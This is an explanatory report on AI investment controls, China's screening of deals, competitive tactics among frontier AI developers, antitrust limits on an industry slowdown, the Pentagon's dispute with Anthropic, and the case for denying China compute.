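| A model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations | Notify | Prohibited |
| A smaller model meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Notify | Prohibited |
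| A smaller model for other commercial uses | No restriction | Prohibited |

(Under the current rule, models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA have a lower limit of 10^24 operations for the prohibition.)

Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped the compute limits because AI is changing too fast for regulators to identify advanced models by any single number. Rhodium expects the new definition to include agent software, drones, driverless cars and industrial robots. A Chinese company with a small photo-sorting model would apparently be as off limits to investors as DeepSeek. The Treasury would also lose information because investors would stop notifying it of lawful AI deals.

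The proposal would keep the notification requirement mainly for hardware. For example, investors would have to report stakes in companies that make or test ordinary chips, while investments in high-bandwidth memory and several optical components for data centres would be prohibited. A notifiable deal would be prohibited if the Chinese company or an affiliate were on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the US military links to China's armed forces. The Entity List already has this effect. The proposal would also add biotechnology and prohibit investment in most of it.

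News reports differ on the proposal's $50,000 threshold. The ABC News article says the rule would apply only to investments above that amount. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says the threshold would exempt investors only from notification, and only if their deals total no more than $50,000 over the previous 12 months. Prohibited investments would remain prohibited at any size. Radar Digital's account is more specific, and if it is correct, the threshold would not help anyone investing in a Chinese AI developer.

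The exception for publicly traded shares matters much more. It lets Americans buy shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange, in Hong Kong or elsewhere, as long as the purchase brings no special rights such as a board seat. The proposal would keep a similar exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether such exceptions let American money support Chinese technology with military uses.

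The Treasury asked for comments by 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules remain in force until the starting date set in the final rule, which will not apply to earlier deals. China's commerce ministry said the proposal stretched the idea of national security too far and reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026).

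### One investment under both rules

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for a small stake in a private Beijing company that develops language models. The current rules apply because the fund is a US person, the company is Chinese and the deal is a purchase of shares. The company's models are for general commercial use, so how the rules treat the deal depends on the compute test.

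Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters active for each token) × (tokens of training data)

Suppose the company's best model matches DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. This is well above the limit for notification and about a third of the limit for prohibition. The fund can therefore complete the deal but must notify the Treasury within 30 days afterwards. It can also advise the company, introduce it to customers and take a board seat.

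If the company then trained a model with four times as much compute, about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, the fund could not buy more shares. The fund could not have made even the first investment if the company had been on the Entity List, as Z.ai has been since January 2025.

Under the proposed rule, the fund could not buy the stake, regardless of the calculation. The ban would apply even if the fund cut its investment to $20,000 or bought through a Singapore subsidiary it controls. The fund could ask the Treasury for an exemption in the national interest, or wait for the company to list on a stock exchange and buy ordinary shares.

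### Foreign money coming in

Governments screen inbound investment deal by deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews purchases that could give a foreigner control of an American company. A 2018 law also lets it review some smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can attach conditions to a deal, such as denying the investor access to technical information, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

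Bloomberg reported in 2023 that a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had led Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain, an American start-up designing AI chips. But the US government has not tried to keep out all Gulf money, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. The Trump administration wants to make it easier for investors from countries it trusts to invest. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on faster reviews and a scheme for familiar investors in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

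US allies have built similar systems. Since January 2022, British law has required buyers to get approval before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Japan requires foreigners to file in advance for stakes as small as 1% in some listed companies, though many passive investors are exempt. In the European Union, national governments make the decisions. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a law that would require every member state to screen investments in sensitive technologies, including some kinds of AI.

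Outbound rules are much rarer among allies. The European Commission asked member states in January 2025 to review their companies' investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology, but did not ask them to block any. A French or Japanese fund can therefore often make a deal that its American competitor cannot. The COINS Act directs the US government to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to use trade agreements to press for them.

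### China's reviews and the Manus deal

China also screens foreign buyers. Under rules in force since 2021, foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a Chinese company in a sensitive field such as important information technology. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, runs the reviews with the commerce ministry. China can also restrict sales through its export controls on technology. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to its control list, so TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would need permission to sell them.

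The best-known case is Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user). The American venture firm Benchmark invested in it in 2025, and the company then moved its headquarters to Singapore. The US Treasury reviewed the investment but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify the review after the move. The proposed test of where a company does most of its business is probably a response to this case.

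Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation within days. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and told the companies to unwind it, even though Manus was by then a Singapore business.

China has since tightened its rules on money and assets leaving the country. A new regulation on outbound investment adds broad national-security review and penalties that can apply to individuals, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*. If a Chinese founder moves abroad to attract American investors, the United States may still treat the company as Chinese, and China may now stop it from leaving.

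### Who pays for Chinese AI

American investors used to matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in a 2023 study, *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, that Americans took part in 401 of 2,299 deals from 2015 to 2021, or about 17%. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, which was 37% of all the money the companies raised. That total includes money from other investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller, but few funding rounds disclose how much each investor paid.

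US venture investment in China was falling before the US government restricted it. It dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022 across all industries, according to the data company PitchBook. In June 2023, Sequoia Capital, one of the most important American investors in Chinese start-ups, announced that it would split off its Chinese business. The executive order came in August 2023 and took effect more than a year later, so it cannot have caused the 2022 fall, although some investors may have expected it. China's crackdown on its own technology companies and its long pandemic lockdowns had also made investors nervous. The order probably made the decline harder to reverse.

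Chinese technology companies filled part of the gap. Alibaba put about $800 million into Moonshot in the year to March 2024. The state is another large source of funding. In January 2025 a national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Two months later Z.ai raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. Gulf investors have also put in money, on a smaller scale. Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that had to give up its shares in Rain, joined a $400 million funding round for Z.ai in 2024.

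Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about $558 million and $619 million. Under the exception for traded shares, an American fund that could not lawfully have bought a stake in Z.ai the month before could buy its shares once trading began. The money from most such purchases goes to earlier shareholders rather than the company, but strong demand raises the share price and lets the company sell new shares on better terms. The restrictions have therefore changed the form of American investment in Chinese AI, but it is unclear how much they have reduced the total.

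These sums are modest for an AI developer. Z.ai's listing would have paid for about 11 months of operation at the company's early 2025 rate of spending, and MiniMax's for about 18 months at its own rate. The share sale that Anthropic proposed in November 2026 would raise nearly 50 times as much as the two Chinese listings combined.

### Do the investors matter more than their money?

Biden's order was partly about the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment, such as management help, contacts with other investors, access to markets and a better reputation. The case for outbound screening therefore holds even if China has plenty of money, because a well-connected venture firm can help a start-up hire a senior engineer or find its first large customer, and a government fund may be much worse at this. The exceptions fit this reasoning, since someone who buys a few shares on an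 exchange gives the company no advice. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in the ABC News article that capital can speed up military technology as much as a technology transfer can.

The usual objection to restricting investment is that Chinese developers are short of chips, not cash. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Liang's own hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, which had no outside venture investors at the time and still produced V3. This is good evidence that a Chinese developer can become one of the leading AI companies without American money or advice, but weaker evidence about other companies, because few have a founder with a hedge fund.

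For most developers, shortages of money and chips are also hard to separate. Compute was the largest expense at both Z.ai and MiniMax, so a company with more money could rent more chips, at least where the rules on remote access allow it. But extra money helps less if a company cannot lawfully get better chips at any price. Tighter chip controls therefore make limits on investment less important, except where a richer company can pay smugglers or fund the development of Chinese chips.

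If American investors' advice and contacts matter, they should matter most to young companies. Venture deals made up 91% of the American transactions that Weinstein and Luong counted. Z.ai and Moonshot are already well known and can attract staff and customers without an American backer. A ban on American investment in all Chinese AI companies would affect later start-ups more. Any slowdown among them would take years to appear and would be hard to distinguish from the effects of China's economy and the chip controls.

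## How companies and campaigners put pressure on a rival's funding and supplies

A company cannot ban people from investing in its competitors, but it can try to make it harder for those competitors to get money, chips or customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can gain by making a competitor's inputs more expensive, even if its own costs also rise.

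Suppose two AI developers, A and B, sell interchangeable services. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − P units in total. Each company decides how much to sell, given what the other is selling. Under these assumptions, a company's most profitable sales are:

units sold = (100 − 2 × own cost per unit + rival's cost per unit) / 3

Suppose Companies A and B each have costs of $40 a unit. Company A signs long contracts for most of the available chips, at a premium that adds $3 to its unit cost. Company B then has to find scarce chips at short notice, which adds $12 to its unit cost.

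| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit, A and B | $40 and $40 | $43 and $52 |
| Units sold, A and B | 20 and 20 | 22 and 13 |
| Market price | $60 | $65 |
| Profit, A and B | $400 and $400 | $484 and $169 |

Company A has raised its own production cost, yet it earns 21% more. In this market, the tactic is profitable for A whenever B's cost rises by more than twice as much as A's. Customers get 35 units instead of 40 and pay more for each.

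The older worry in competition policy was predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitor gives up. Raising a rival's costs is a more credible threat, according to Hviid and Olczak's summary in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, because it can be profitable at once and does not require the rival to leave the market. A classic example involves electricity, which AI developers also need. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly paid power companies to refuse service to competing producers. *Exclusion and Antitrust* points out that Alcoa was not buying any electricity from those companies itself.

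### Asking investors to stay away

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and asked the investors not to fund five companies it regarded as close competitors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The five were Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the business software company Glean. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI made clear in negotiations that it expected exclusivity. The request was not legally binding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024).

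Such requests used to be normal in venture capital. Clark observed at the time, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, that OpenAI's request stood out because investors were increasingly backing several competing AI developers as a hedge.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later denied in sworn testimony that the company had forbidden investors to back competitors. He said that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in a competitor. That condition is much more ordinary than a ban, since an investor with a seat on a competitor's board could pass on what it learned.

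Whichever account is right, the request did not stop OpenAI's rivals from raising money. xAI raised $6 billion within three months, and Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion the following spring. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, TechCrunch counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors among its backers, including Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. These investors evidently did not think OpenAI could punish them without hurting itself.

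### Reserving chips and memory

Long supply contracts are harder to judge, because a company that buys scarce parts for its own use leaves fewer for its competitors, whether or not it means to. In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of 900,000 wafers of memory a month, which press reports put at around 40% of world output. Memory prices rose steeply over the following months. Other AI companies were also buying more, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to the increase. Higher prices probably hurt makers of phones and personal computers more than other frontier developers, who could outbid them.

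A supplier can also hold back a developer by insisting on being its only source. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years while building its own AI products. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had limited OpenAI's computing power and thereby raised the price of ChatGPT. They asked for triple damages and for Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025). In September 2026 the judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the dispute to private arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. OpenAI had long before then negotiated an end to the exclusivity and was renting from several of Microsoft's competitors.

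### Cutting off access to models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. The main target is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers and so acquires some of that model's abilities cheaply.

Anthropic has gone further and refused to serve particular companies. In June 2025 it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The purchase fell through for other reasons, and Anthropic restored access once Windsurf had a different owner. That August Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following week, so the cut-off is very unlikely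 to have delayed it.

These bans are difficult to enforce against customers who lie about who they are. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services when, in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. A ban makes copying more expensive, because the copier has to pay for false identities and ways around the blocks, but by Anthropic's account this one did not prevent copying on a large scale.

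### Lobbying and lawsuits

Companies can also ask a government to restrict rivals in ways they cannot. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that pose security risks. Several American states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, but no general ban followed. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter export controls on chips, and Nvidia has lobbied against them. No lobbyist is solely responsible for the existing controls, which have hurt Chinese developers far more than any company's contract terms have.

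Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and later started xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning itself into a profit-making business. The suit threatened OpenAI's funding because a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, agreed in 2025, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. Musk also led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets in February 2025. OpenAI's board rejected the bid, and the company called it a sham, but a public offer of that size made it harder to put a low value on the charity's stake.

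In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring or to stop the alleged pressure on investors. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, in time to keep SoftBank's money, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI paid legal fees, lost management time and faced some embarrassing disclosures, but the case did not visibly reduce its capital.

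Musk's companies brought another suit over customers, this time against Apple and OpenAI. Liedtke (2025), in *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI*, describes a complaint that accuses the two companies of teaming up to thwart competition in AI. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone, and the complaint alleges that this shut out competing chatbots such as xAI's Grok. In autumn 2025, a Texas judge allowed the case to go ahead.

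### Where competition law draws the line

American law restricts agreements between competitors much more than decisions a company makes alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as a pact to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A company acting alone usually breaks the act only if it has monopoly power or is close to getting it. Anthropic could therefore refuse to sell Claude to OpenAI with little legal risk, but an agreement between Anthropic and Google that neither would sell to OpenAI would put both at serious legal risk.

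Exclusive deals with suppliers or investors fall in between. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed asking whether a contract substantially raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether this gives the company power to raise its own prices. The contract in the numerical example above does both. OpenAI's request to investors probably didn't substantially raise competitors' costs, because they went on raising billions. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine gives lobbying special protection, allowing competitors to jointly petition the government even for rules that would ruin another company.

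Competition law also hinders companies that want to restrain themselves together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court.

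The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and the lobbying doctrine makes roughly the same distinction. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says he also fears that AI "could kill us all", but he objects to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies.

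To win, the subscribers will have to show an agreement. Four executives did not obviously promise each other anything by endorsing an idea in public, and courts generally require more than parallel behaviour. But if the companies later delayed models on similar schedules, the September statements would look much more like evidence of an agreement.

A good motive might not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Companies that agreed to build AI more slowly because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument. An agreement on how to test models for dangerous abilities looks legally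 safer, since competitors often set technical standards together.

Amodei asked in his essay for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. The companies have apparently sought a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their approaches to Congress and regulators. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the leading companies want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust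 exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and cited the engineers' case. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves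 more room for joint safety work than the companies suggest.

That seems right for sharing test results or reporting incidents, but it is much less clear for an agreement to delay a product, which a slowdown would require. A Justice Department letter also would not stop subscribers from suing. Companies that want certainty would need Congress to change the law or the government to impose the delay itself.

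### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The US government is also a large customer, and in 2026 it used that position to put pressure on Anthropic, an American frontier developer. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

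President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the Pentagon more typically uses this label for companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

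The Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised military tasks. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work. It does not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

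On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to hear this one too.

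The direct loss was small, since the whole $200 million contract would have paid for about one day of Anthropic's spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect loss could have been much larger, because many big companies do defence work and might have dropped Claude to be safe. Anthropic's finance chief warned in March that the government's actions could cost billions of dollars in revenue that year. Nobody knows how many customers stayed away, but Anthropic still made an operating profit in the quarter after the designation and went ahead with preparations for its share sale.

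The Pentagon wanted to change Anthropic's contract terms, not to slow AI development. Anthropic neither accepted the new terms nor slowed its work. The Pentagon found another supplier in OpenAI, which announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Anthropic still fears that other companies will now accept terms they would once have refused.

### Boycotts, staff and shareholders

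OpenAI's agreement set off one of the few consumer boycotts of an AI company to have a measurable effect. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to cancel ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that on 28 February, the day after the announcement, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI added language to its agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott changed the contract, but it moved customers to another frontier developer, so it didn't help campaigners who want both companies to slow down.

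Skilled staff are harder to replace than subscribers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. Appeals to stop building frontier AI have achieved less. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company agreed to their demands.

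Shareholders have mostly used resolutions to request information. A trade-union proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote in 2024, a high figure for a proposal that management opposed. Most such resolutions in the United States are advisory even if they pass. At Alphabet and Meta, they cannot pass without the support of the founders, whose special shares carry more than half of the votes. OpenAI is still a private company, so ordinary investors have no vote there.

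Local opponents of data centres have probably interfered with supplies more than any of these campaigns. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, estimated that they blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of the opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and noise rather than dangerous AI. Many delayed projects eventually go ahead, and a developer refused in one county can apply in another, so the lasting loss of computing power is smaller than the $98 billion estimate suggests.

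### What fossil-fuel divestment achieved

Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, to put pressure on it. There is no large divestment movement against AI like the one against fossil fuels. More than 1,500 institutions, with around $40 trillion under management, have promised to divest at least partly from fossil fuels, and economists have had over a decade to study the results.

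When a pension fund sells its oil shares, someone else buys them, so the oil company suffers only if a lower share price makes new capital more expensive. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that this effect is too small to change companies' investment decisions. Ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise a target's cost of capital by one percentage point, because the remaining investors need only a slightly better return to hold the unwanted shares. In a 2013 study, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University also expected little direct effect. They thought stigma mattered more, since a disreputable industry finds it harder to recruit staff and fend off legislation.

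A listed company can replace shareholders more easily than lenders, because its shares have millions of potential buyers but it has relationships with only a few banks. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée of Harvard Business School studied banks that had stopped lending to the coal industry. They found that coal companies that depended on those banks could not fully replace the loans and became more likely to close power plants.

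Frontier developers need outside money, so they are more exposed to funding pressure than oil companies, which can pay for new wells out of their profits. But much of the outside money comes from chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from AI's growth and are unlikely to join a boycott. The coal research suggests that campaigners would do better to approach the banks that lend for data centres than to ask pension funds to sell Alphabet shares, although private credit funds might replace the banks.

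Higher financing costs can also make a company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that heavily polluting companies pollute more when their financing costs rise, probably because cleaner methods need money up front and only pay off later. An AI developer short of cash might likewise cut its safety research before cutting the training run for its next product.

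## The case for denying rivals compute

Supporters of denial want to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese developers. Some mainly fear what China's government and armed forces would do with powerful AI, while others mainly fear that developers anywhere will build systems they cannot control, and hope that a long American lead would leave room for caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears both. He published his best-known statement of the case, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasons step by step. In it, he called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

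Two statements to Congress in 2026 put security first. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, is Matt Pottinger's January testimony to a House committee. Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. *AI and the American Dream* (2026) is David Feith's June statement to the Senate Banking Committee. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, also answered the usual objections one by one.

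The full case has six premises. Both groups of supporters accept the ones about chips, but they disagree about what a lead is for.

| Premise | Supporters who care mainly about security | Supporters who care mainly about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Compute largely determines how capable AI is | Accept | Accept |
| The United States and its allies control the chokepoints | Accept | Accept |
| China cannot replace them soon | Accept | Accept |
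| A lead protects against hostile military use | Main reason | Many accept |
| A lead gives time for safety work | Seldom mention | Main reason |
| Scarcity gives leverage for a later agreement | Seldom mention | Some accept |

### Why compute comes first

Supporters of denying China compute admit that it has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity and data. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Feith expects compute to be the "decisive factor" in the competition.

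The technical reason is that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei thinks a tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

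Chinese executives also describe compute as their main problem. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business as calling limited computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. These statements are fairly good evidence, because an executive who wanted Washington to drop the controls would do better to call them useless.

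### How long the chokepoints will last

In his FDD testimony, Pottinger calls access to the best chips America's "ace card". But the United States shares control of the supply chain with its allies, and Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools are still looser than American ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Feith thinks this equipment may matter more than the chips, since a country that buys it can make its own chips for years rather than just getting computing power today.

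Supporters believe China is far from making enough good chips. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei said that China would probably close this gap in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thinks this hardly matters, because he expects the critical period for AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The case for denial therefore depends on a forecast about AI as well as one about chips. If the most important advances come in the late 2030s, China may have its own supply by then. Amodei has since written that he would oppose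 chip sales even on a much longer timeline, because China will build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

For denial to work, China must also be unable to smuggle the chips it cannot make. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The estimates Feith cites suggest that he was too optimistic. They put the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022), with a middle estimate of about 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. At the rough price in Amodei's essay, $1 billion for 50,000 chips, the middle estimate would be about $13 billion of hardware, although newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national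 security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smuggling was taking place. Supporters of denial conclude that the government should enforce the controls better.

### Why efficient Chinese models have not changed their minds

DeepSeek's success convinced many people that the controls had failed or backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently.

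Amodei replied that DeepSeek had done impressive engineering but had not broken the trend of falling training costs. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $6 million. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and Amodei considered it the better model. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, a gap he estimated as a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates implied that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier.

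DeepSeek was not especially short of chips either. It reportedly had about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Amodei guessed was a third to a half of what the major American developers had. This weakens the claim that DeepSeek defeated the controls. It also makes DeepSeek's record up to then weak evidence of how the controls affect a developer that is severely short of chips.

The more general argument is that a new method helps everyone who learns it, and helps most where there is most compute to apply it to. Amodei's invented figures fit a simple formula:

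score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(spending in millions of dollars × efficiency)

Suppose that an American developer spends $100 million, a Chinese developer spends $10 million and both start out equally efficient. They score 60% and 40%. If both then adopt a method that makes training ten times as efficient, they score 80% and 60%, and the gap is still 20 points. If only the Chinese developer has the method, both score 60%, but the American developer regains its advantage once it learns the method too. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them. Amodei adds that developers respond to such savings by spending the same money or more to train a better model, rather than by buying fewer chips.

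Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about the competition with China, calls better algorithms "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, so a developer with more compute should find more of them. If AI systems take over much of this research, that advantage should grow.

The formula also shows a limit of denial. After the new method spreads, the Chinese developer scores 60%, the American developer's earlier score. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about 20 months. If its own compute also triples every year, the wait falls to about 11 months. Denial on this scale delays a rival by a year or two. That may be enough to stay ahead, but it will not permanently prevent a rival from gaining a particular dangerous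 ability.

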